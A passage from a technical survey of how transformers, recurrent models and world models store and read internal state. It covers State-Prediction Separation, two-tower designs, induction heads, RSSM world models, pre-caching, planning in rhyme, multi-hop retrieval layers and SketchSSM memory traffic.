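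$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{present prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{state for later tokens}}\Big].$$

Both parts pass through the same vector. The equation does not show that they conflict, because features that help with the present prediction might also help later. Earlier work found some *pre-caching*, which is computation at one token that serves only later predictions. Monea and colleagues propose that the two parts compete, and that a model would predict better if each had its own vectors.

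### Paired slots

Their architecture, State-Prediction Separation (SPS), inserts an extra token after every input token, so that the sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ becomes $x_1, \rho_1, x_2, \rho_2, \dots$. Every $\rho_i$ starts from the same learned vector and has the same position code as $x_i$, and the same weights process both. The model predicts the next token only at $\rho_i$. An attention mask determines what each slot can read:

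| Slot | State slots it can read | Prediction slots it can read |
|---|---|---|
| $x_i$ | $x_1$ to $x_i$ | $\rho_{i-64}$ to $\rho_{i-1}$ |
| $\rho_i$ | $x_1$ to $x_i$ | $\rho_{i-64}$ to $\rho_i$ |

At position 100, for example, the prediction slot can read all 100 state slots, but only the prediction slots from position 36 onwards. The KV cache keeps state-slot entries permanently and drops prediction-slot entries once they leave the 64-token window, so its permanent part is no larger than an ordinary transformer's cache. When the model generates text, it processes $x_i$ and $\rho_i$ together in one step.

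The separation is partial. Each prediction slot reads its own state slot, so the current prediction error still helps train the state. State slots can also read recent prediction slots, and SPS worked best with a small window of them rather than none.

### Results from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters

Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared SPS with an ordinary transformer and with two controls that also had a second slot for every token. The *double memory* control keeps the entries of both slots permanently. The *delayed state* control keeps the prediction slots' entries permanently but drops the state slots' entries after 64 tokens, so one vector again has to carry both the state and the prediction. The table gives the error on new text in *nats*, the unit of the logarithmic loss.

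| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Double memory | Delayed state | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

SPS lowered the error by 0.042 nats at the smallest model size and by 0.068 at the largest, where it typically gave the correct token about 7 percent more probability than the ordinary transformer did. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 3.1 points. The ordinary transformer still performed worse than SPS when trained on twice as much data.

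Each training step of SPS takes up to twice the computation of an ordinary transformer's. At equal computation, the best ordinary transformer was ahead by 0.045 nats on the smallest budget, and SPS overtook it only near the largest budgets tested. SPS is therefore most attractive when text is scarcer than computing power. It generates text at most 10 percent more slowly than an ordinary transformer, because hardware can process two tokens in nearly the same time as one.

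Extra memory cannot explain the improvement of SPS over the ordinary transformer, since the double memory model used at least 75 percent more memory and still did worse than SPS. Extra computation explains part of it. The delayed state model, which does exactly as much computation as SPS, achieved half of the improvement at the smallest size and about 70 percent at the largest. Separation accounts for the remaining 0.019 to 0.021 nats. That amount hardly changes with size, so the growing advantage of SPS comes from the extra computation.

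Separation made a larger difference on text from other sources, where SPS beat the delayed state model by 0.05 to 0.10 nats on four collections. The main results come from one training run per model, but SPS was again better than all the alternatives when each type of model was trained three times at 131 million parameters.

Monea and colleagues also found that the state slots in SPS received a larger share of their gradient from future errors than the tokens of an ordinary transformer did, and the prediction slots received a smaller share. They then limited trained models to the last 64 permanent cache entries. This hurt SPS 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as it hurt the delayed state model, so SPS depends more on what it has stored.

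These measurements confirm that the mask routes the signal as intended. They are weaker evidence that competition between the two signals was the original problem, because the mask would shift the gradients this way even without a conflict. Not every form of separation helps. When Monea and colleagues stored the state at the inserted slots and predicted from the input slots, performance collapsed for small windows.

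### Cheaper versions

Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, reduced the training overhead by removing the prediction slots from the cache. Their prediction stream reads the state's keys and values but writes none of its own. In a one-billion-parameter model, this lowered the error by 0.028 nats but made training take 1.57 times as long. Turning on the prediction stream after 42.5 percent of training kept 94 percent of the gain and cut the training time to 1.33 times the original. With an equal number of operations, the full version was slightly worse than an ordinary transformer and the late-starting versions were slightly better.

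*Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) uses a similar one-way design. The main path never reads from the prediction branch, so the software can skip the branch while processing a prompt and start it at the last token. The design also had lower error than the comparison model when both were trained on the same number of tokens.

### Induction heads

SPS uses the same weights for both kinds of slot, which makes it hard to tell what each kind contributes. To find out, Kim built models with separate weights and looked for a well-known circuit that uses stored information to copy text.

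Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how this circuit completes a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" again. A *previous-token head* has already recorded at "Byron" that the token before it was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an *induction head* in a later layer attends to the position with that record and makes the model more likely to predict "Byron". As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the circuit needs two layers because "Byron" and the second "Ada" share no information at first.

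Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for the induction circuit in small models but mostly correlational evidence in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies further heads that copy whole words and help with translation. Switching off the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

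In the Ada example, the record at "Byron" is stored state, and the search for it is part of the readout. If state and prediction have separate weights, these two halves of the circuit should appear in different parts of the model.

### Two towers

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, gave each role its own stack of layers, or tower. The state tower is an ordinary transformer without an output layer. The prediction tower has its own vector $p_t$ at each token and reads the state tower's vectors $s_j$ by attention. Leaving out normalization, layer $\ell$ of the prediction tower computes

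$$q_t^\ell = W_Q^\ell\, p_t^{\ell-1}, \qquad (k_j^\ell, v_j^\ell) = W_{KV}^\ell\, s_j^{\,r(\ell)}, \quad j \le t,$$

where $r(\ell)$ is the layer of the state tower that it reads. In the *Two-tower* model, $r(\ell) = \ell$, so each prediction layer reads the state at its own depth. In the *Sequential* model, every prediction layer reads the final state.

No information flows back from the prediction tower or between its positions. The architecture therefore separates updating the state from reading it out, although the state is still a cache that grows with the text. Kim studied both models with six layers per tower (6+6) and with twelve (12+12).

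The circuit did split between the towers. The strongest previous-token head in each state tower put 71 to 89 percent of its attention on the preceding token, compared with 17 to 39 percent in the prediction towers. Kim also found that tokens that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token received 4.4 to 5.2 times as much attention in the prediction towers as they would if attention were spread evenly, and 2.1 to 3.5 times as much in the state towers. State heads therefore did some of the matching too, particularly in the Two-tower models.

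Kim tested whether prediction depends on the stored record by switching off the three strongest previous-token heads in the state tower. On tokens that the model could have copied from earlier text, the error rose by 0.095 to 0.202 nats, compared with 0.007 to 0.020 when control heads were switched off. The increase on these tokens was about two to three times the increase on all tokens. Stricter comparisons with randomly chosen and similar-looking heads gave a clear result only for Sequential 12+12. In the other models, the result depended on which control heads Kim allowed.

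Activation patching supports the same link. Kim repeated a passage of text, then swapped two tokens in the first copy so that the induction circuit would point to a wrong answer. Restoring the output of the strongest previous-token head recovered 23 to 50 percent of the lost preference for the right answer in the Sequential models and 9 to 37 percent in the Two-tower models. Restoring all the state heads at that position in one Two-tower model recovered 77 percent, so no single head carries the full record.

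### What each tower stores

Kim also trained linear probes to identify the previous and the next token from each layer. The table gives the probes' errors at the last layer, in nats. The next-token figure for the state tower is the range across all four separated models.

| Vector | Previous token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| State tower, Sequential 12+12 | 2.03 | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| Prediction tower, Sequential 12+12 | 4.45 | 3.51 |
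| Ordinary transformer, 12 layers | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| Guess from the current token alone | 5.24 | 5.24 |

The state tower retains information about the previous token through its last layer, but predicts the next token barely better than a guess from the current one. The prediction tower loses this information as it builds its prediction. An ordinary transformer loses it abruptly, with the previous-token error rising from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. It therefore already separates the two roles to some extent, since it uses its last layers mainly for prediction.

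The previous token helps with retrieval, and later events never change it. These probes show where the model stores that token, but they do not show that the state tower keeps facts such as the football's location up to date.

Kim then limited what trained prediction towers could read. Restricting them to the nearest 64 tokens raised the error by 0.32 to 0.40 nats, about the same as in an ordinary transformer. In Two-tower 12+12, keeping only the early state layers raised the error 2.5 to 5.4 times as much as keeping a similar number of late ones, yet only the last prediction layer in that model can read the finished state. In SPS no layer reads the finished state, because each layer reads the state that enters it, and switching off the last state layer had no effect on the error.

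### Sequential and YOCO

These results led Kim to try the Sequential model. Switching a trained Two-tower model to reading the final state raised its error by 0.68 nats, so Kim trained the Sequential models from scratch.

Sequential resembles an earlier architecture with a different purpose. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Cache Once*, designed YOCO to save memory. The lower half of its layers uses a cheap form of attention with a small, fixed amount of memory. From the result $X^{L/2}$, the model computes a single set of keys and values,

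$$\hat K = \mathrm{norm}(X^{L/2})\,W_K, \qquad \hat V = \mathrm{norm}(X^{L/2})\,W_V,$$

and all the upper layers read that set. An ordinary transformer stores separate keys and values for every layer. For a model with 65 billion parameters, YOCO shrinks the cache by a factor of about 80. It also processes prompts faster, because the upper layers don't have to run on earlier tokens. For a prompt of 512,000 tokens, the waiting time fell from 180 seconds to less than six. A YOCO model with 3 billion parameters performed about as well as comparable transformers.

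YOCO's upper layers continue the vectors from the lower half, whereas Sequential starts the prediction tower from a fresh embedding of the current token. Sequential also gives every prediction layer its own keys and values. Kim tested these differences in models with 92 million parameters, not counting embeddings:

| Model | Computation per token | Error in nats | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
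| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 2.865 | 2 |
| YOCO-style model | 0.97 | 2.850 | 1 |
| Two-tower 6+6 | 1 | 2.838 | 2 |
| Sequential, continuing the state's vectors | 1 | 2.826 | 1 |
| Sequential, one shared set of keys and values | 1 | 2.816 | 1 |
| Sequential 6+6 | 1 | 2.801 | 2 |
| SPS | 1.83 | 2.797 | 2 |

Sequential beat the ordinary transformer by 0.064 nats with the same computation. It almost matched SPS, and Kim treats differences below 0.005 as ties. Training Sequential on more text, until it had used as much computation as SPS, lowered its error to 2.760. The second embedding table gives Sequential more total parameters, but replacing that table with one learned vector changed the error only to 2.805.

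Continuing the state's vectors raised the loss by 0.025 nats, and sharing one set of keys and values raised it by 0.015. Sun and colleagues accepted both restrictions to save memory. A full YOCO model also uses more efficient attention in its lower half, which Kim left out, so the table shows only the effect of how the upper layers read the state.

Another of Kim's variants also continued the state's vectors but blocked the gradient through that connection, so the prediction error could train the state only through attention. The error rose from 2.826 to 2.846, whereas it should have fallen if competing gradients were the main problem. This is only one run of one design, but it suggests that a fresh vector for prediction helps for reasons besides the routing of gradients.

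About 60 percent of Sequential's gain over Two-tower 12+12 came from words that had not yet appeared in the document. Tokens that completed a repeated pair made up 19 percent of the text but at most 14 percent of the gain. The improvement was therefore not mainly in copying, even though the copying circuit had inspired the design.

### Limits of the comparison

Sequential's lead over the ordinary transformer shrank with size, from 0.074 nats at 11.5 million parameters to 0.042 at 327 million. At 327 million, SPS was ahead of Sequential by 0.028 nats on the same amount of text, but Sequential was still ahead by 0.025 at equal computation. Kim attributes the decline partly to splitting the layers between two towers, which gives each token less depth, and partly to reading only the final state layer. When each prediction layer could learn its own mixture of state layers, the final state layer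 had the largest share, but the later prediction layers took about a third of their input from the first nine state layers. Using these mixtures lowered the error slightly at every size.

Better average prediction did not always bring better retrieval. After further training on long texts, Sequential 6+6 found a five-digit key hidden in 4,000 tokens 91 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the ordinary transformer. In 32,000 tokens, it found the key 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the ordinary transformer. These figures come from one run per model.

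All of Kim's models trained on one collection of web text, with the same learning rate at every size. Most of the main comparisons use two runs, and many of the controls use one. The largest comparison involved 327 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

The lower error doesn't imply a more accurate world state. Neither Monea and colleagues nor Kim tested whether separation improves state tracking, and Sequential could make it harder because only its state layers can pass intermediate results from token to token. If these layers combined shuffles in pairs, six could cover 64 shuffles and twelve could cover 4,096. The prediction layers of Sequential 6+6 could combine several stored results, but they could not share the outcome with other positions.

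### Latent dynamics for control

A robot's planner has to predict the result of an action, such as turning left, before the robot takes it. No camera image of the result exists yet, so the model has to update its state without one. This requires a learned transition from one state to the next, separate from the decoders that turn a state into an image or a reward.

The best-known design is the *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018 for a system called PlaNet and later used in the first three Dreamer agents. Despite its name, its update is nonlinear, unlike Mamba's. The state has a recurrent part $h_t$, which carries information forward, and a random part $z_t$, which represents what the model cannot predict with certainty. With $a_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for the camera image, the model computes

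$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(transition)} \\
\hat z_t &\sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{(guess without the image)} \\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) && \text{(estimate with the image)} \\
\hat o_t &\sim p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t), \quad \hat r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{(image and reward decoders).}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a camera films a ball rolling behind a box. While the ball is visible, the model uses each image to correct its estimate of the ball's position. A single image does not show the ball's speed, so $h_t$ has to accumulate that information over several images. Once the ball is behind the box, the images no longer show where it is, and the transition has to keep updating the estimated position until the ball reappears.

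The RSSM thus learns approximations to the two steps of the belief update in a hidden Markov model. In its basic form, training minimizes

$$-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\,\big].$$

The first two terms favor states from which the decoders can recover the image and the reward. The last term, weighted by the constant $\beta$, measures how far the model's estimate of the state without the image is from its estimate with the image. Reducing this difference trains the model to predict what the next image will show.

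To plan, the model takes in no images and uses $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$. It can then predict the reward at each step of a possible series of actions without generating images. Dreamer trains its policy, the part that chooses actions, on these imagined sequences.

An RSSM has no access to old images, so if it correctly predicts where a hidden ball will reappear, the information must have come through its state. This is more direct evidence of a maintained state than questioning a transformer provides. The prediction alone still does not show whether the state contains the ball's present position or older positions and speeds from which the decoder computes it.

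The image decoder also affects what information the state keeps. Errors in a large, unimportant background can add more to the reconstruction loss than errors in a small ball, so the model may use much of its limited state for the background. The reward term counteracts this only for things that affect the reward.

### Persistent state in video models

Most large video generators have no such compact state. In the survey that calls them "stateless", Wang and colleagues contrast the learned transition $S_{t+1} \sim P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$ with a model that predicts the next observation directly from the earlier ones:

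$$O_{t+1} \sim P(O_{t+1} \mid O_{1:t}, A_t).$$

Such a model advances the world by adding each new frame to its history. Many related architectures keep only the last $k$ frames. At 24 frames per second, a window of 240 frames covers ten seconds. If a cup stays out of view for longer than that, no frame in the window shows it, and the model has to invent the cup's appearance and position when the camera returns. Keeping the full history avoids this loss, but memory and computation grow with the video's length.

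Wang and colleagues divide the remedies into two groups. Some methods manage the history, for instance by choosing which cache entries to keep. Others compress it into a compact state that the model carries forward, as an RSSM does. The compact state takes a constant amount of memory and compute but may omit detail needed for a later frame. Dreamer 4, published in 2025, moved the Dreamer line towards keeping a history by replacing the recurrent state with a transformer that attends to a limited window of past frames.

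Some video generators let every frame attend to later frames while they produce the whole clip. They have no step that turns an earlier state into a later one, so their videos can look consistent without any forward simulation. The text prompt can also make a model appear to know physics. Wang and colleagues note that a model may show an apple falling because it represents the physics of the scene, or because the prompt mentions a falling apple.

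### Objectives for a compact state

A model's training objective also affects whether it forms a compact state. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze small transformers and trained a decoder to reconstruct 512 tokens of text from the final layer's vector at the last token. After ordinary next-token training, the decoder recovered 5.0 percent of the tokens, hardly more than the 4.7 percent for an untrained network. It recovered 33.5 percent when the transformer had instead been trained to reproduce its input.

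This fits Kim's finding that the last layers of a transformer drop stored information as they form a prediction. The text is still available to the model in the cache. A world state also does not need to preserve the wording of the story, so full reconstruction is the wrong standard for it.

Other objectives train a model to form a compact belief state instead of a copy of the text. Monea and colleagues mention two of these and regard them as compatible with SPS. The Belief State Transformer, which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2025, encodes the beginning and ending of a text separately. It is trained to predict, from both vectors together, the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the ending. Because it must do this for many possible endings, the vector for the beginning has to contain whatever affects how the text could continue.

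Jayden Teoh and colleagues train a transformer on next-token prediction and a second task, in which a small network predicts the transformer's vector at the next position from its vector at the current position and the next token. The second task trains the transformer to form a state that follows the rule $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_{t+1})$, which its architecture does not require. The two tasks correspond to the two conditions in Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's theorem, so a model that met both exactly could predict the whole future from its vector at one position, without using its cache.

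## When the state is computed and how fast it is read

There are three ways to measure how quickly a model can use a stored fact. The first is the number of tokens that pass before the fact affects the output. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, needed hundreds of numbers after a sudden jump before its predicted spread settled. The second is the number of layers retrieval takes. In the belief stories, the last token held the position of the right drink many layers before it held the drink's name. The third is the time the hardware needs.

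These measures do not combine into one ranking. A faster chip shortens only the third. A transformer can fetch a word from 30,000 tokens earlier in a single layer, but the chip has to read a very large cache to do so.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why the vector at one token may help with predictions at later ones. The first is *pre-caching*, in which the model does computation that is useful only for later predictions. The second is *breadcrumbs*, features that the model computes for its present prediction that also turn out to be useful later.

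Wu and colleagues separated pre-caching from breadcrumbs with *myopic training*, which blocks the training signal that each token would otherwise receive from errors at later tokens. Later tokens can still attend to earlier ones, but the earlier vectors are not trained to be useful to them. A myopic model therefore has breadcrumbs but no pre-caching, so its additional error compared with an ordinarily trained model measures how much pre-caching contributes.

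They first tried this on a task that requires preparation. At each step the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. It has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if the switch is on,} \\ x_n & \text{if it is off.} \end{cases}$$

A two-layer transformer can compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives, store the result, and add up ten stored values when the switch is on. If it didn't store these values in advance, its second layer would have to compute ten sines at once. The switch is on with probability $p = 0.01$ at each step, so there is a 90 percent chance that the model will never need a particular value. Ordinary training still produced this pre-caching, with an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes, which cannot compute a sine themselves,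 found the value after the first layer.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had an error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so breadcrumbs alone provided 94 percent of the benefit of context. However, the texts were only 64 tokens long, so pre-caching had little opportunity to help. Wu and colleagues also continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

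### Features that do not help the next prediction

A third explanation is that a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at token 20, the model may also compute it at token 5, where it has no use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this *circuit sharing*. They split the training signal for a feature into a direct part from the next prediction, a pre-cached part from later predictions, and a shared part that does not pass through the feature's vector.

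In Othello, the direct signal supported the representation of squares that affect the next legal moves, but had no clear effect on the other squares. The pre-cached and shared signals supported those other squares, which were still harder to decode. This helps explain why Othello models tend to confuse boards that have the same legal next moves.

In small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. Probes for parts of speech and other grammatical features did about as well as with ordinary training, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching. The two studies' gaps are not directly comparable because Wu and colleagues still let later errors train the weights that turn earlier vectors into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too, which makes it harder for a model to learn how to retrieve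 earlier information.

They also studied the much larger Gemma 2 2B. They erased one feature at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each later token $j$. The ratio

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high for features that mainly affect later predictions. If erasing a feature at "garden" changes the next prediction by 0.2 and later predictions by 0.6 in total, $Q$ is 3. Features with very high or very low values often had to do with code or other formal text.

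Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead. These maps relied less on features with a high $Q$ than on features that mainly affect the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for a model's ability to anticipate coming words. It is weaker evidence about world states, because the football's location may affect no prediction until a question arrives hundreds of tokens later, and a map trained to predict only a few tokens ahead would miss it.

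### Planning horizons

How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed the activations for a prompt into a small set of codes, and did the same for the final activations behind each output token. They then measured the *mutual information* between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

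In text from an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's activations and later tokens was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. It did not fall in this way in a path-finding task, where the prompt lists the connections in a network and the model writes a route from a fixed start node to a fixed goal node. On short routes, the prompt's activations were more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. The second node has to connect to the goal, so working backwards from the goal would produce this pattern.

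Each network had two correct routes and one decoy. When the model wrote one correct route on the short version, its prompt activations had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes the ratio was 1.45. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference. Mutual information does not show that a model uses what its activations contain, and a prompt can determine much of what follows without any planning.

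Rhyming verse allows a causal test. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could select "rabbit" before it starts the second line, or improvise the line and select a rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares both "rabbit" and "habit" in advance.

Evidence from open models is mixed:

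- In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes at the line break could predict a rhyme word that came eight tokens later on average, much better than similar probes could predict the eighth token ahead in ordinary text. This ability appeared only in the larger models.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that editing rhyme features changed the final rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The edits also changed the words leading up to it. But when an unedited model continued from those words, it returned to the original rhyme about 60 percent of the time, so the words had not prepared the new rhyme well.
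- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 models, starting at one billion parameters.
- In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), edits at the line break never changed the rhyme in small models, although the same edits worked at the last word.

The last result does not rule out planning in small models, because the edits targeted individual features and could have missed a plan spread across many features.

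### The layers that fetch a word

Counting layers requires a different kind of experiment, one that limits the layers in which the answer position can get its information. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, prompts such as "einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They let the model read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers.

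No window in the first half of the network produced a correct answer. Two groups of layers in the second half contributed the most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while the layers around 24 contributed little. Blocking these two groups from attending to the name also caused the most errors.

Retrieval happens late, but it depends on computation at earlier tokens in the early layers. When He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model often gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it often failed to identify the person at all. Letting the other words attend to the name in just layers 5 and 6 reversed much of the effect.

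### Two-step questions

Late retrieval becomes a problem when an answer requires two facts in a row. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the *bridge*, and then to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) located these steps by copying a vector into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. The paper compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own. The table gives the average layer at which each stage first became detectable.

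| Model | Two-step answer | Bridge readable at "Imagine" | Information reaches the last token | Final answer readable at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | right | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| | wrong | 11.9 | 7.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | right | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| | wrong | 29.2 | 20.1 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | right | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| | wrong | 4.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 |

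When the LLaMA 3 models answered correctly, the stages came in the expected order. When they failed, the bridge became readable later, after information had moved to the last token. Pythia 6.9B does not fit this pattern, since its bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in correct answers.

If the second step starts too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this by *back-patching*, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and resumes the computation from there. This corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They counted a failure as corrected if patching between any pair of layers gave the right answer, so these rates measure what more processing could achieve rather than what a usable method would.

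Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured when the bridge has to be available. Shi replaced the vector at the end of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person, with the model's own vector for the right country. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this helped with the second step between layers 2 and 10, but not in late layers. At its best, the replacement gave 60 to 90 percent of the accuracy the model reached when the question named the country outright. The model kept reading the bridge for the second step until layer 24.

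Besides being computed in time, the bridge must be in a form that the second step can use. Models fine-tuned on a person's new citizenship could name the new country almost every time. But when Shi asked for that country's head of state, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 30 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for similar questions about facts it already had. At layer 24, the vector for the person's country was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 percent of questions. Training that vector to match the one the model produces when it reads the new country's name raised accuracy to 71 percent.

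Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a related failure in an eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026). The bridge was available by layer 5. The model could combine it with a second fact that had appeared in other two-step training questions, but always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own. The lower layers retrieve the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers only have to pass it to the output and never learn to look those facts up. When the researchers ran the same four layers twice, the second pass could use the lookup learned for the first, and the model generalized to all the test questions. This builds the idea of back-patching into the architecture.

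For longer chains, the order of the steps is less clear. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same decoding method to Llama 3 8B. In four-step questions, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. Two-step questions showed no reversal. The paper suggests that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later attention layers select among them. A readable answer at layer 4 may therefore be only a likely candidate. Biran and colleagues had excluded questions that a model could answer without the first entity or the first relation, to avoid counting such guesses as reasoning.

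*AttentionRetriever* (2026) provides some evidence for the usual order in long documents. When one part of a question depended on the answer to another, models from three families tended to focus on the passage for the dependent part in later layers.

### Why each token requires reading the state

Retrieval time depends largely on how much data the chip has to move. A transformer has to read its full cache to generate each token, because attention uses every stored key and value. A recurrent layer has to read its whole state matrix and write the updated matrix back. The chip's fastest memory is too small to hold all this data between tokens, so the chip has to move it again for each one.

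Consider a transformer with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128, and 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. For each token and head it stores one key and one value. After 32,768 tokens, its cache takes up

$$32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 32{,}768 \approx 4.3 \text{ GB}.$$

A recurrent model with 32 layers and sixteen 128-by-128 matrices per layer stores

$$32 \times 16 \times 128 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 17 \text{ MB},$$

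however long the text is. This is as much as the transformer's cache holds after 128 tokens. If the chip's memory delivers 3 terabytes per second, reading the cache takes about 1.4 milliseconds and reading the recurrent state about 6 microseconds.

Both models also have to read their weights, so the recurrent model would not generate text 250 times as fast. Reading 8 billion 16-bit parameters adds 5.3 milliseconds per token, which brings the total to about 6.8 milliseconds with the cache and 5.3 with the recurrent state. The difference grows when a server handles many requests together, because it can read the weights once for the whole batch but each request has its own cache or state. For 16 requests, reading the caches takes 23 milliseconds and reading the states takes 0.09. Sharing one read of the weights also helps explain why the second slot per token in SPS slows generation so little.

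Small states allow larger batches, but once a batch is large enough, reading and writing the states also takes substantial time. With 512 requests, the states in this example add up to 8.6 GB, and the chip takes almost 3 milliseconds to read them and the same time to write them. *SketchSSM* (Kwon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured three hybrid models at the largest batch that fit in memory. The recurrent layers took 42 to 75 percent of the time needed to generate a token.

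### SketchSSM

Writing to the state less often reduces this traffic. ReplaySSM keeps recent keys and values in a small buffer and adds them to the state once every several tokens, but it still reads the full state for every token. Over 16 tokens, the standard method does 16 reads and 16 writes, while ReplaySSM does 16 reads and one write. This reduces the traffic by a factor of 32/17, or about 1.88.

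SketchSSM also avoids most of the reads. Between two updates the stored matrix $M$ stays the same and only the query changes. Suppose that a query $q$ is approximately a combination of a few fixed vectors $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_G$. Because multiplication by a matrix is linear,

$$Mq \approx c_1\,(M\omega_1) + \dots + c_G\,(M\omega_G).$$

The method computes the products $M\omega_1, \dots, M\omega_G$ once, when it updates the state, and stores them as a *sketch*. For each new query, it needs only the coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_G$, which come from a second small matrix. It computes the contribution of the tokens still in the buffer exactly.

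With eight vectors and a 128-by-128 state, each read covers 2,048 numbers instead of 16,384. The approximation works because a layer's queries vary mostly in a few directions that matter for the output. Four vectors preserved 88 to 98 percent of the output's squared length on average. Kwon and colleagues choose the vectors in advance from Wikipedia text and give more of them to the heads where errors would do the most harm.

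The table compares SketchSSM with pruning, which makes the state itself smaller. The ranges cover four hybrid models. The benchmarks test mathematics, science and programming, and the recall tests use texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Method | Reduction in state traffic | Change in average benchmark accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | none | – | 98.3 to 100% |
| SketchSSM, 8 vectors on average | 9.4 to 10.7 times | about none | 98.0 to 100% |
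| SketchSSM, 4 vectors on average | 11.8 to 12.8 times | at most 2.4 points lower | 97.9 to 100% |
| Removing 75% of the state | 4 times | 74 to 88 points lower | 43.1 to 76.7% |

Storing the state in 8-bit numbers also cut the traffic by a factor of about four, but lowered benchmark accuracy by 1.6 to 30.6 points. Pruning and lower precision put errors into the state, and later updates carry them forward. SketchSSM updates the full state exactly and approximates only what the model reads from it. A read error can still affect later layers and the generated text, but it does not directly corrupt the state.

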